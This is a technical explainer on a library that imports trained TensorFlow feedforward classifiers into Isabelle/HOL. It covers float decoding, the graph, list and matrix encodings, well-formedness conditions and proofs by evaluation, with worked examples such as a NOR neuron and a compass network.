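# Importing TensorFlow classifiers into Isabelle/HOL and proving their properties by evaluation

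## What it means to prove something about a trained classifier in Isabelle/HOL

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks definitions and proofs written in a formal language. TensorFlow is a software library for training neural networks. Achim Brucker and Amy Stell, computer scientists at the University of Exeter, built a framework that reads a trained network exported from TensorFlow and defines it in Isabelle/HOL as a function on real numbers. The user can then prove theorems about what that function returns. For example, they might prove that every image within a certain range of noise gets the same label as the clean image.

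### What a feedforward classifier computes

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. The input is a list of numbers, for instance the grey value of every pixel in an image. In a feedforward network these numbers pass through layers of simple units called neurons, always from the input towards the output and never in a loop. Each neuron multiplies every value it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. Brucker and Stell (2026), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, the document that accompanies their library, use the textbook formula for a neuron with m inputs:

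y = φ(β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, β the bias and φ the activation function. The two activation functions that matter most for the examples are the identity, which returns its argument unchanged, and the binary step, which returns 0 when its argument is zero or less and 1 otherwise. A layer is dense if every neuron in it receives every output of the previous layer.

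The last layer has one neuron for each class, and the neuron with the largest output determines the predicted class. The library finds it with `pos_of_max`, which returns the position of the largest number in a list, counting from zero. In a tie it returns the earliest position, so a network whose outputs are all equal still predicts a class. The library therefore also defines a stricter property, which requires the largest output to exceed the next largest by a chosen margin.

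Training sets the weights and biases. Brucker and Stell begin after training has ended and take the numbers as they are.

The library's documentation contains the parameters of a neuron small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, weights of −4.73 and −4.61, and a bias of 2.27 (all rounded). With the binary step as its activation function, it behaves as follows when each input is 0 or 1:

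| x₁ | x₂ | β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.27 − 4.73 = −2.46 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.27 − 4.61 = −2.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.27 − 4.73 − 4.61 = −7.07 | 0 |

The neuron outputs 1 exactly when both inputs are 0, so it computes the logical function NOR. Few readers would guess this from the three numbers without doing the arithmetic, and in a network with thousands of weights, even the arithmetic gives a person little insight.

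### One input, or all inputs in a set

Each row of the table is a statement about a single input, which one establishes by putting in the numbers and calculating. Ordinary software testing works the same way, and so do many of the library's proofs. For the compass network, one of the library's examples, Brucker and Stell prove how the network classifies four particular pixel patterns.

Testing individual inputs cannot prove a statement about infinitely many of them. Suppose, for example, that each input of the NOR neuron may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.24, perhaps because a sensor is noisy. A short argument covers every such pair of inputs. Both weights are negative, so the sum falls whenever either input rises. The sum is therefore lowest when both inputs are 0.24, where it is 2.27 − 0.24 × (4.73 + 4.61), or about 0.03. This is above zero, so the neuron outputs 1 for every pair in the range.

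The margin is small. When both inputs are 0.25, the sum drops just below zero and the output changes to 0. A tester who tried only 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would have seen only 1s and would not have known how close the boundary was. In larger networks the same effect produces adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ from a correctly classified one by a change people hardly notice but that receive a different label. A theorem over a range rules them out within that range but does not cover inputs outside it.

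A user can prove a statement about a finite set of inputs by proving it for each input in turn. For example, nine pixels that are each black or white allow 2⁹ = 512 images, which would take 512 proofs. This no longer works if the pixels can be any shade of grey, and the proof has to treat the inputs as variables. The library contains proofs of this kind for its grid network, in which each of four pixels ranges over an interval.

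### Definitions, theorems and the kernel

The argument about the corner of the square is ordinary mathematics, where people make mistakes, particularly when working with hundreds of long decimal numbers. Proof assistants are designed to catch these mistakes.

Work in Isabelle is organized into theories, which *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022) describes as collections of formal definitions and theorems about the things defined. Every object has a type. For example, a function of type `int ⇒ real` takes an integer and returns a real number. "HOL" stands for higher-order logic, which treats functions as objects like any other, so users can state a theorem about a whole network as easily as about a number.

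In the library's list encoding, a network becomes a function that takes a list of real numbers and returns a list of real numbers, or `None` (no result) if the input is ill-formed. For the compass network, Brucker and Stell prove that the function returns a result exactly when the input list has nine entries.

A definition introduces a new name for something the logic can already express. For the compass network, the library defines `classify_as xs n` to mean that the network returns a result for the input `xs` and that the largest number in that result is at position `n`. This fixes what "the network classifies this image as class 0" means in every later theorem, but it does not establish how the network classifies any particular image.

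A theorem is a statement that Isabelle has accepted as following from the definitions and the rules of the logic. Only the kernel, a small part of the system, can build theorems, and it does so by the basic rules. The rest of Isabelle is large and contains elaborate automation, but that automation has to send its steps through the kernel. A bug in the automation therefore usually leads to a failed proof, and a false theorem would require a fault in the kernel itself. For this reason, users of such systems trust them more than a program of similar size that simply prints "verified".

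Users seldom write out kernel steps. They state a theorem and name a proof method, a procedure that searches for a derivation or computes one. A typical proof in the library's source is a single line, such as `by(simp add: Let_def)`, where `simp` calls the simplifier and the rest names the definition to unfold. If the method fails, the statement is unproved but may still be true, and the user tries another method or breaks the proof into smaller steps.

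Some methods are an important exception to the rule about the kernel. They get an answer by running a program outside it, called an oracle, and Isabelle accepts that answer as a theorem and records where it came from. The library uses one of these methods, `eval`, for several of its results, so two theorems that look alike can depend on different amounts of trusted software.

The kernel also doesn't check whether the definitions describe the intended network. A theorem about the compass network concerns a function on exact real numbers, while TensorFlow calculates with 32-bit floating-point numbers and rounds at each step. If the import had swapped two weights, every proof about the resulting function would still be valid, but it would be about the wrong network. Anyone relying on a theorem therefore needs separate reasons to think that the Isabelle function agrees with the TensorFlow network.

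### Having the weights inside the logic

Other projects use proof assistants to reason about neural networks without defining the networks there. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), a tool named Vehicle generates an Isabelle file with a locale, a module that bundles assumptions. In the locale, the network is a fixed but unspecified parameter, and the properties that an external program has verified are assumptions about it. The user then proves that a larger system, such as a vehicle with a neural controller, behaves safely if those assumptions hold. In the similar design for Imandra, another prover, the network is an opaque function and its verified properties become axioms.

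This division of labour suits people whose main interest is the larger system, but Isabelle has no access to the weights and cannot recheck the external program's results. Brucker and Stell instead include every weight and bias in their definitions, so users can in principle prove any property of the network inside Isabelle without trusting an outside verifier, unless they choose a method that relies on one. However, Isabelle then has to do the arithmetic, which limits how large the network can be.

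*Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* also differs in direction. It uses Isabelle's code generator to turn functions defined in Isabelle into executable code, whereas Brucker and Stell import an existing network into the logic.

### Why certification prompted the work

Brucker and Stell were motivated by industrial certification. They cite BS EN 50128 (2011), which covers software for railway control and protection systems, and the Common Criteria (2017), which covers information technology security. According to them, the highest assurance level of such standards requires a formal, mathematical specification of the system, so that it can be formally verified. Developers must also be able to trace each requirement from its first statement to the test cases for the implementation.

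Isabelle/HOL was already in use in this field. *Used Formal Methods* (Blasum, Havle and Tverdyshev, 2015), a report from a European project on secure virtualisation, argues that the project's formal methods and model are sound. Its keywords include Isabelle/HOL, the Common Criteria and the operating system PikeOS. Even a complicated operating system has source code that engineers can read and annotate.

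In *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, Brucker and Stell (2023) point out that the tools and techniques for certifying high-assurance systems depend on program code that people can analyse, verify and test. Formal verification, they explain, usually starts from something like source code in a language with a precise mathematical meaning, which a trained neural network does not normally have. People can read the code that trains the network, but they cannot tell from it which images the finished network will classify as stop signs.

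Defining the network in Isabelle/HOL partly fills this gap, because it provides an object with an exact meaning, about which one can state and prove requirements. The compass network's 46 weights and biases remain as opaque in Isabelle as they were in TensorFlow. "Specification" can mean a precise description of what a system does or a statement of what it ought to do, and the import provides only the first. Someone still has to decide, for instance, that changing a pixel by 0.04 must not change the label, and justify that figure to an assessor. The 2023 paper therefore accompanies the formal model with a discussion of desirable properties for networks in critical applications.

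The work demonstrates, on small examples, a kind of evidence that certification at the highest levels calls for and that neural networks have lacked, but the work itself is not a certified product.

### From the 2023 prototype to the library and thesis

The work has appeared in stages. Brucker and Stell published the conference paper in March 2023, in the proceedings of FM 2023, a formal methods conference in Lübeck. The paper presented a way to express feedforward networks in Isabelle/HOL and a prototype that could import them from TensorFlow, demonstrated on a digit classifier.

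In 2024 the pair, together with Teddy Cameron-Burke, published a formally verified interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers and guarantees that the resulting range contains every possible value. For inputs between 0 and 0.24, it gives a range of 0.03 to 2.27 for the NOR neuron's weighted sum. This calculation replaces the argument about the corner of the square, and a machine can repeat it for other neurons.

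Stell submitted a doctoral thesis in July 2025 and, as Brucker reported in *Congratulations to Amy on passing her PhD viva!*, passed the oral examination with minor corrections. Stell (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems*, applied interval arithmetic to networks and proved general facts about how they behave on ranges. One of these is Lipschitz continuity, which bounds how far the output can move when the input moves by a given amount. The thesis also set out a method for verification with three approaches:

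- **Closed-form verification** derives an explicit formula for the network's output and reasons about the formula.
- **Interval analysis** gives up some precision in order to handle larger problems, and its bounds remain sound.
- **Interval refinement** cuts the input range into smaller pieces and repeats the analysis on each, which brings the bounds as close to the truth as the user likes.

The library is an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle developments. An early copy of its document, Brucker and Stell (2025), *Formalizing Neural Networks*, is dated 17 November 2025, and a later one is from April 2026. Unlike the prototype in the conference paper, the library is a maintained set of theories that others can build on. It represents networks as graphs of neurons and as sequences of layers, and it includes proofs relating these representations, the import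 command and worked examples. Brucker and Stell refer readers to the thesis for the verification method and further examples. The thesis lists a second archive entry, on verifying feedforward networks, as still to be submitted, so part of the method was not yet in the archive in mid-2025.

These publications use three example networks. The compass network classifies a pattern of nine pixels as north-west, north-east, south-east or south-west. The grid network classifies a greyscale image of 2 × 2 pixels as showing a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. The digits network, used in the conference paper, recognises digits on a dot-matrix display. The compass and grid networks come with the library, so anyone who installs Isabelle can rerun their proofs.

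## Importing a trained TensorFlow network

To import a network into Isabelle, a user trains it in Python, exports it to two files, and calls a command that reads the files and defines the network in a theory. A second command loads test inputs and TensorFlow's predictions for them.

### Training and exporting

The library's manual, by Brucker and Stell, contains a complete Python script for training and exporting a network. The script uses Keras, the part of TensorFlow for building networks layer by layer. It creates a dense layer with a single neuron, trains it for 7,500 rounds on the four rows of the NOR table, and saves it with `save_keras_model`. This function comes from TensorFlow.js, a version of TensorFlow for web browsers, and writes the network in its file format.

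The script uses the hard sigmoid as the neuron's activation function. For an argument v, this function returns 0 if v is below −2.5, 1 if v is above 2.5, and 0.2v + 0.5 in between. The NOR neuron's weights and bias also work with the hard sigmoid in place of the binary step. The neuron then returns about 0.95 when both inputs are 0 and about 0.03 or less in the other three cases.

The export consists of a JSON file and a binary file that contains the trained weights. JSON is a human-readable text format for lists and named values. For the compass network, the JSON file lists an input layer for nine values, a dense layer of three neurons and a dense layer of four. Both dense layers have the activation function `linear`, TensorFlow's name for the identity. The file also records settings used only during training, such as a learning rate of 0.001. Its "weights manifest" gives the name, shape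 and number type of each block of weights, and the name of the binary file.

The binary file contains the numbers one after another, in the order of the manifest. Each number takes four bytes, so the compass network's 46 weights and biases take 184 bytes. The prototype that Brucker and Stell presented in 2023 already read both files.

### Decoding the binary file

The University of Exeter's *Infrastructure for Importing TensorFlow Models*, the theory that contains the importer, uses the NOR neuron as its example. The manifest's two entries are `dense/kernel`, with shape [2, 1] (weights for two inputs and one neuron), and `dense/bias`, with shape [1]. The binary file therefore has 12 bytes, for two weights and one bias.

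Each number is a 32-bit floating-point number, or float. One bit gives the sign s, eight bits give an exponent e, and 23 bits give a fraction f. Except for special cases such as zero, the value is

(−1)ˢ × (1 + f / 2²³) × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷

The file is little-endian, which means that the least significant byte of each number comes first. In hexadecimal notation, the first weight is `AA 6B 97 C0`, and the importer has to read it as `C0 97 6B AA`. This gives s = 1, e = 129 and f = 1,534,890, so the weight is

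−(1 + 1,534,890 / 8,388,608) × 4 = −4,961,749 / 1,048,576

or exactly −4.73189258575439453125. A program that took the bytes in the opposite order would get about −2 × 10⁻¹³. It would probably not report an error, because almost every pattern of 32 bits is a valid float.

For this weight, the importer produces −4.7318925857543945. It has already left out the last four digits of the exact value.

### Calling the import command

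In an Isabelle theory, the user then writes a line such as this one:

```
import_TensorFlow compass file "model/model.json" as seq_layer_list
```

The user chooses the name `compass`. The last word, the target, determines how the library represents the network. The command checks that it has an encoder for this target, parses the JSON file, and looks for the binary file in the same directory. It replaces the manifest's reference to the binary file with the decoded numbers and passes the result to the encoder, which makes the definitions.

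| Target | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| `json` | The contents of the exported files as a term in the logic |
| `digraph`, `digraph_single` | A graph of neurons and edges |
| `seq_layer_list` | A sequence of layers that hold lists of numbers |
| `seq_layer_matrix` | A sequence of layers that hold vectors and matrices |

If the user leaves out `as` and the target, the command uses `json`. The resulting term includes everything in the export, even the learning rate, but no function that computes the network's output, so anyone who wants to prove something about predictions has to name one of the other targets.

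The manual lists the targets `json`, `digraph`, `digraph_single` and `seq_layer`, but the examples use `seq_layer_list` and `seq_layer_matrix` instead of `seq_layer`. The code that registers the list encoding also uses `seq_layer_list`. `seq_layer` is probably left over from a version with only one layer encoding, and users should follow the examples.

A target is available only if the user's theory builds on the library theory that defines it, which for `seq_layer_list` is `NN_Layers_List_Main`. Brucker and Stell designed the importer as a general parser to which other packages can attach encodings, so users can add a new representation without changing the code that reads the files.

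### From floats to quotients of integers

Isabelle's real numbers are exact, and the importer has to write each weight as a term of that type. It does this with a quotient of two integers. One weight in the compass network's second dense layer, for example, becomes

41,088,365 / 1,000,000,000

which is 0.041088365. This number cannot be the exact value of the float. Every float is an integer divided by a power of two, or an integer multiple of one. In lowest terms, the quotient is 8,217,673 / 200,000,000, and its denominator is divisible by 5. The importer has therefore kept a rounded decimal.

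The size of the rounding error is also known in this case, because the JSON file contains the same weight a second time, among the starting values for the second dense layer. All 16 of these values agree with the imported weights and biases up to rounding. The second copy of the weight is 0.04108836501836777, which matches the float 5,514,787 / 2²⁷. The imported value differs from this float by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Neighbouring floats of this size are about 4 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so the rounded decimal still identifies the right float.

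The compass network's weights have six to nine significant digits in Isabelle, which is consistent with a conversion that writes the shortest decimal that still recovers the float. In the 12-byte example, the importer kept 17 digits, so the decimal is closer to the float but still not exact.

The network in Isabelle thus differs slightly from the one in TensorFlow even before any calculation. The difference is harmless for a theorem about inputs for which one class clearly scores highest, but the two networks could give different answers for an input almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. An importer could avoid this source of error by writing each float as an exact quotient, such as −4,961,749 / 1,048,576, which Isabelle accepts as a real number.

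### What the command defines and proves

With the target `seq_layer_list` and the name `compass`, the command generates the following:

| Name in Isabelle | Content |
|---|---|
| `compass.Layers.dense_input`, `compass.Layers.dense` and so on | One constant for each layer, with its size and any weights, biases and activation function |
| `compass.Layers` | The list of all layers in order |
| `compass.φ_compass` | The activation table, which assigns a function to the name of each activation function that the network uses |
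| `compass.NeuralNet` | The network, which combines the layers and the activation table |
| A theorem with a name ending in `_axioms` | A proof that the network is well formed |

Each constant comes with a theorem that states its definition, such as `compass.NeuralNet_def`, which users can refer to in their own proofs. The imported network has four layers, although the JSON file lists three, because the importer adds a final layer named `OUTPUT` that passes on the four values it receives. The graph targets generate similar definitions for neurons and edges.

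The proof of well-formedness shows that the network meets the assumptions of a locale. For the list encoding there are five:

- The first layer is an input layer.
- The last layer is an output layer.
- All layers in between are of other kinds.
- Every function in the activation table returns a list of the same length as the list it receives.
- The sizes fit together. A dense layer must have one bias and one list of weights for each neuron, each list must have one weight for each incoming value, and the activation table must contain the layer's function.

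Once Isabelle has proved these assumptions for a network, every theorem of the locale applies to it. For example, it follows without any calculation with the weights that the compass network returns a result exactly when its input has nine entries. Isabelle proves the assumptions during the import, using the method the user selects with the proof mode.

The last assumption can reveal some errors in the import, such as a missing weight or weights in the wrong arrangement. TensorFlow stores the first dense layer of the compass network as nine rows of three weights, one row per input, while the list encoding needs three lists of nine, one per neuron. If the importer failed to rearrange them, the locale proof would fail, because a layer of three neurons cannot have nine lists of weights. In a layer with as many neurons as inputs, however, both arrangements have the same shape, and the proof would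 succeed even with the wrong one. The locale has no assumptions about the values of the weights.

### Loading test data

The command `import_data_file` reads a table of numbers from a text file and defines it as a list of lists of real numbers. For example, after `import_data_file "model/input.txt" defining input`, the user can refer to the first row as `input!0`. The file has one row per line, with spaces between the numbers. The function `savetxt` in NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, writes files in this format.

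The compass example loads three files, one each for the test inputs, TensorFlow's predictions for them, and the four images that the classification theorems are about. Brucker and Stell then prove a short lemma for each image that gives its pixel values. The image for north-west, for instance, is `[1,1,1, 1,1,0, 1,0,1]`. These lemmas let readers see which image a later theorem concerns without opening the data file.

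The command stops with an error if an entry is not a number, but it doesn't check that all rows have the same length. A row with eight pixels would load without an error, and the compass network would return no result for it. A separate step uses the predictions to compare the imported network with the original.

### Which networks the importer accepts

The importer recognises only input, dense and output layers. It does not recognise convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, or recurrent, pooling or normalisation layers. The library's formal model also has a layer that only applies an activation function, but the importer does not recognise it. A Keras user should therefore specify the activation function as part of the dense layer, as the script in the manual does.

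The importer also has a fixed list of 18 activation functions. Fourteen correspond to functions in TensorFlow: linear, softsign, sigmoid, swish, tanh, ReLU, ReLU with adjustable parameters, GELU, softplus, ELU, SELU, exponential, hard sigmoid and softmax. The binary step and the sign function are also on the list, although they do not appear in the library's table of TensorFlow equivalents. The library defines other functions, such as the Gaussian, that the importer doesn't recognise, so users can use them only in networks they write by hand.

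The remaining two approximate the sigmoid and softmax. Both functions use the exponential function, whose values are usually irrational. The approximations replace it with the first terms of its Taylor series, 1 + x + x²/2 + …, which Isabelle can calculate exactly for any fraction. With few terms, the result can be far from the original. When both inputs of the NOR neuron are 0, only its bias of 2.27 remains. The sigmoid of 2.27 is about 0.91, but the version that stops at x²/2 gives about 0.43. If the neuron counted as active above 0.5, the approximation would change its answer. A user who chooses an approximation therefore proves theorems about a different network and has to show separately that the difference is small enough.

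GELU needs similar care. TensorFlow has an exact and an approximate form, and the library defines only the approximate one. Brucker and Stell mention that another entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs contains the error function, which could be used to define the exact form. Their table of equivalents refers to TensorFlow 2.8.0, so users of other versions should check that each name still stands for the same function.

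### The importer is outside the kernel

The code that reads the two files is ordinary Standard ML, the language most of Isabelle is written in. It parses the JSON text, decodes the floats, converts them to decimals, arranges them in layers and constructs the terms for the definitions. Isabelle checks that these terms have the right types, but no theorem relates them to the bytes in the files.

A mistake in the import code cannot make the logic inconsistent, because a network with the wrong weights is still a legitimate function. It can, however, lead the user to prove true theorems about the wrong network.

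If the importer read the first number in the 12-byte file as the bias and the other two as the weights, the NOR neuron would have a bias of −4.73 and weights of −4.61 and 2.27. With the binary step, it would return 0 for all four combinations of 0 and 1, and Isabelle would prove this. The locale proof would also succeed, because the neuron would still have two weights and one bias. The theorem would be true of the imported neuron but not of the one TensorFlow trained, which returns 1 when both inputs are 0.

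The unverified part would be smaller if the library loaded the bytes into Isabelle as a list of numbers and decoded them with a function defined in the logic. Users could then prove that the decoding follows the formula for floats, and would have to trust ML code only to copy the bytes. The library instead offers two partial checks: a comparison of predictions on test data and, for one example, a comparison with a network that Brucker and Stell wrote by hand.

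### Comparing the import with a hand-written network

The hand-written network is a version of the compass network in the graph encoding. It has 20 definitions for the neurons, including the input and output nodes, and 43 for the edges. For instance, the definition of the edge from neuron 9 to neuron 12 gives it the weight 8,217,673 / 200,000,000, which is 0.041088365 from above as a fraction in lowest terms. Brucker and Stell then import the same network with the target `digraph_single` and prove that the two versions are equal.

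To prove that the two networks are equal, Isabelle first computes both lists of neurons and checks that they are equal, and does the same for the edges. Each graph is constructed from its edges, so the graphs are also equal. Checking every possible activation function shows that the activation tables agree. The two networks are therefore equal, as are the functions that compute their outputs, so any theorem about one network also holds for the other.

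This is good evidence that the importer correctly connects the neurons and places each weight and bias. It is weaker evidence that the importer decodes the binary file correctly. The hand-written weights have the same rounded digits as the imported ones, so Brucker and Stell probably copied them from numbers a program had already decoded. If that program was the importer, a decoding error would appear in both versions and the proof would still succeed.

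The proof also covers only one network in one encoding. The examples for the list and matrix encodings contain hand-written compass networks with different weights. For instance, the first hidden neuron has a bias of about 0.092 in those examples and about 0.007 in the graph example. Brucker and Stell prove that these networks are well formed but do not compare them with the imported ones.

Users who want this assurance for their own network could print the trained model's weights in Python and use a short script to generate the second version from that output. The script would also be unverified, but an error would go unnoticed only if the same error occurred in both the script and the importer. A script is also the only practical option for a network with thousands of weights, which would be too many to write out by hand.

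## Choosing between graph, list and matrix encodings

A network can be imported as a graph of neurons or as a sequence of layers whose weights are stored as either lists or matrices.

Brucker and Stell recommend the list encoding for most practical work. They optimised it for execution and usually prefer it for verifying a particular network. They consider matrices more suitable for reasoning about the model itself, such as proving a theorem about all networks of a certain kind. The graph encoding is closest to how textbooks describe networks.

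### A small layer as an example

A dense layer with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how the encodings differ. The first neuron is the NOR neuron, with weights −4.73 and −4.61 and a bias of 2.27. The second has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5. Both use the identity as their activation function, so their outputs are simply the weighted sums. If both inputs are 1, these are

- 1 × (−4.73) + 1 × (−4.61) + 2.27 = −7.07
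- 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5

### The graph encoding

A vertex of the graph is an input `In`, an output `Out` or a `Neuron`. Inputs and outputs have only an identification number. A neuron also has an activation function φ, a bias β and a learning rate α, which has no effect on predictions. The example layer has six vertices:

```
In 0
In 1
Neuron ⦇φ = Identity, α = 1, β = 2.27, uid = 2⦈
Neuron ⦇φ = Identity, α = 1, β = -1.5, uid = 3⦈
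Out 4
Out 5
```

An edge has a weight ω, a source `tl` (tail) and a target `hd` (head). Four edges carry the layer's weights, and two more connect the neurons to the outputs:

| From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −4.73 |
| 1 | 2 | −4.61 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

The complete network is a record containing this graph and an activation table. The graph must have no parallel edges, and each vertex must have a unique number. These numbers must increase along every edge, which rules out cycles. A further locale requires the inputs to be exactly the vertices without incoming edges and the outputs to be exactly those without outgoing edges.

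Users who write a graph by hand can build it from a list of edges with `mk_nn_pregraph`. The function leaves out any edge that would violate the basic conditions, so Brucker and Stell can prove that the result always meets them. If a user accidentally gives two vertices the same number, some edges disappear without an error message, so it is worth proving that the finished graph contains every edge on the list.

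The function `predict_digraph_single` computes the value that arrives at the end of a given edge. (In Isabelle, the part of the name after `predict` is a subscript.) It works backwards from the output:

1. If the edge starts at an input, the value is the input multiplied by the edge's weight.
2. If it starts at a neuron, the function first computes the values of all edges that lead into that neuron.
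3. It adds these values and the bias, applies the activation function, and multiplies the result by the edge's weight.

For the edge from 2 to 4, the two incoming edges contribute −4.73 and −4.61. Adding the bias gives −7.07, which the last edge multiplies by 1. The recursion always ends because a counter starts at the number of edges and falls by one at each step back.

In step 3, the function collects the contributions from a neuron's incoming edges in a set, which contains each element only once. Both edges into the second neuron contribute 1, so a set of plain numbers would add up to 1 instead of 2, and the neuron would return −0.5. The definition avoids this by pairing each contribution with the number of the vertex it came from.

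Working backwards also repeats calculations. In the compass network, each of the four outputs depends on all three hidden neurons, and the function evaluates those neurons again for each output. This takes 4 × (1 + 3 + 27) = 124 calls for a graph with 43 edges. The difference grows quickly with depth because the number of calls depends on the number of paths through the network. A network with four inputs, three hidden layers of 16 neurons and three outputs has 624 weights but 4 × 16³ × 3 = 49,152 paths.

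The target `digraph_single` is for activation functions that take one number and return one number, which excludes softmax because it needs the values of a whole layer. The target `digraph` allows activation functions on lists, but its prediction function is a placeholder that returns an error for every input. A user can import a network with this target and inspect its structure, but cannot compute or prove anything about its predictions without writing a prediction function.

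The graph encoding allows connections that skip layers, such as an edge from an input straight to a neuron in the last layer. The importer only handles networks made of successive layers, so this matters only for networks that users write themselves.

### The list encoding

The two layer encodings share one datatype, in which a layer is `In`, `Out`, `Dense` or `Activation`. An activation layer applies a function without any weights. The types of the biases and weights are parameters. In the list encoding, the biases are a list of numbers, and the weights are a list that contains one list for each neuron:

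```
Dense ⦇name = STR ''dense'', units = 2, φ = mIdentity,
       β = [2.27, -1.5],
       ω = [[-4.73, -4.61], [1, 1]]⦈
```

The activation function takes the list of all the layer's sums and returns a list of the same length, so softmax presents no difficulty. To compute the layer's output for the input `[1, 1]`, the function `predict_layer_l` does the following:

1. It pairs the inputs with each neuron's weights, which gives `[(1, -4.73), (1, -4.61)]` and `[(1, 1), (1, 1)]`.
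2. It multiplies the numbers in each pair and adds the products, which gives `[-9.34, 2]`.
3. It adds the biases, which gives `[-7.07, 0.5]`.
4. It looks up the activation function and applies it to the list.

The documentation also mentions a step that transposes the weights, but the definition has none. The importer has already grouped the weights by neuron.

For a whole network, `predict_seq_layer_l` applies this function to one layer after another and passes each result on to the next. Functional programmers call this a fold:

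```
predict_seq_layer_l N inputs = foldl (predict_layer_l N) (Some inputs) (layers N)
```

The fold computes each neuron only once, unlike the graph function. The compass network needs 27 multiplications in its first dense layer and 12 in its second.

### The matrix encoding

In the matrix encoding, the biases form a vector and the weights a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. This is also how TensorFlow arranges them. The example layer becomes

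```
Dense ⦇name = STR ''dense'', units = 2, φ = mIdentity,
       β = vec_of_list [2.27, -1.5],
       ω = mat_of_cols_list 2 [[-4.73, -4.61], [1, 1]]⦈
```

Here `mat_of_cols_list 2` builds a matrix with two rows from a list of its columns. The prediction for a dense layer is now a single expression, in which v is the vector of inputs and f the activation function:

f(v · ω + β)

For the example this is

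(1, 1) · ( −4.73 1 ; −4.61 1 ) + (2.27, −1.5) = (−9.34, 2) + (2.27, −1.5) = (−7.07, 0.5)

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. `predict_seq_layer_m` folds this calculation over the layers in the same way as the list version.

The vectors and matrices come from `Jordan_Normal_Form`, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs in which all matrices of real numbers have the same type, whatever their size. The functions `dim_row` and `dim_col` return the numbers of rows and columns as ordinary values. Isabelle's analysis library instead makes the dimension part of the type, so a vector with three entries and a vector with four have different types.

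Storing matrix dimensions as values suits neural networks because all elements of a list must have the same type. The compass network has a 9 × 3 matrix in its first dense layer and a 3 × 4 matrix in its second. If the sizes were part of the types, these layers could not be in the same list. The disadvantage is that Isabelle's type checker cannot detect multiplications of matrices with incompatible sizes. Users have to prove that the sizes are compatible, so many matrix lemmas have assumptions about dimensions.

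### Optional results and the consistency conditions

Functions in higher-order logic must return something for every argument of the right type, even a list of the wrong length. Without precautions, the list encoding would return a plausible but meaningless answer for such a list, because Isabelle's function for pairing two lists stops at the end of the shorter one. For the one-element input `[1]`, it would pair 1 with −4.73 and ignore the second weight, and the layer would return `[-2.46, -0.5]`, its correct answer for `[1, 0]`. In the matrix encoding, if the input were too long, the computation would use entries outside the matrix, whose values are unspecified.

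The layer encodings return either a list or vector of outputs wrapped in `Some`, or `None`. Before computing a layer, the prediction function checks that the layer is consistent with the number of input values. If the check fails, the result is `None`, and every later layer passes `None` on.

For a dense layer with u neurons that receives n values, the conditions are as follows:

| Requirement | List encoding | Matrix encoding |
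|---|---|---|
| The layer has neurons and inputs | u > 0 and n > 0 | u > 0 and n > 0 |
| One bias for each neuron | `β` has length u | `β` has dimension u |
| Weights for each neuron | `ω` has length u | `ω` has u columns |
| One weight for each value received | Every list in `ω` has length n | `ω` has n rows |
| A known activation function | The activation table contains `φ` | The activation table contains `φ` |

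Each of the other kinds of layer must have at least one unit, and exactly as many units as the number of values it receives. For the first layer, n is the length of the input, and for each later layer, it is the number of units in the previous layer. This works because the locale also requires activation functions to preserve length.

For a well-formed network, prediction returns `None` only when the input has the wrong length. The library also has simpler prediction functions that omit all checks, with proofs that they give the same outputs for well-formed networks and inputs of the right length.

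The graph encoding also returns an optional result, but a missing input does not make the computation fail. The edge that starts at the missing input produces an error with the value 0, and the next neuron adds this 0 to its sum and returns a successful result. For the input `[1]`, the graph version of the example layer returns −2.46 and −0.5 as valid results. The compass network in the graph encoding would classify an image with eight pixels as if the ninth were 0. Users should therefore include the correct number of inputs as an assumption in their theorems.

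One pair of lemmas in the library is weaker than it looks. The names `img_length` and `img_deg` suggest that every result has as many entries as the network has outputs. The list version is

∃ y. (predict_seq_layer_l N xs = Some y ⟶ length y = out_deg_NN N)

This condition only requires that *some* list y satisfies the implication, and any list of the right length does, whatever the network returns. The useful version would begin with "for all y". That version follows from the other conditions, because each consistent layer returns as many values as it has units, but users who need it have to prove it themselves.

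### The proof that lists and matrices agree

The theory `NN_Layers_Main` contains functions that convert a network between the list and matrix layer encodings. `nn_list_to_matrix` turns each list of biases into a vector and each list of weight lists into a matrix, and wraps every activation function to accept and return vectors. `nn_matrix_to_list` does the reverse. Brucker and Stell prove that both conversions preserve well-formedness and that converting a consistent network to the other encoding and back gives the original network.

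The main theorems concern predictions. To compare them, the library defines `predict_seq_layer_m'`, which converts an input list to a vector, runs the matrix prediction, and converts the result back to a list. The first theorem covers a network N in the list encoding and an input list xs, under two assumptions:

- The layers of N are consistent with an input of the length of xs.
- Every function in the activation table of N preserves the length of its argument.

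It then follows that

predict_seq_layer_l N xs = predict_seq_layer_m' (nn_list_to_matrix N) xs

The second theorem starts from a network in the matrix encoding. Under the corresponding assumptions for vectors and matrices,

predict_seq_layer_m' N xs = predict_seq_layer_l (nn_matrix_to_list N) xs

Both equations hold exactly, with no rounding tolerance, over any commutative ring, including the integers, rationals and reals. The library names the theorems `precdict_seq_l_eq_m` and `precdict_seq_m_eq_l`, with "precdict" for "predict".

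The first assumption restricts each theorem to inputs of the right length. This is no real limitation for a well-formed network, because both predictions are `None` when the length is wrong and therefore still agree.

The proof of the first theorem is an induction on the list of layers that covers all inputs at once. If there are no layers, both functions return the input, and converting a list to a vector and back does not change it. Otherwise, the proof compares the two encodings on the first layer:

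- **Input and output layers** pass on their values in both encodings.
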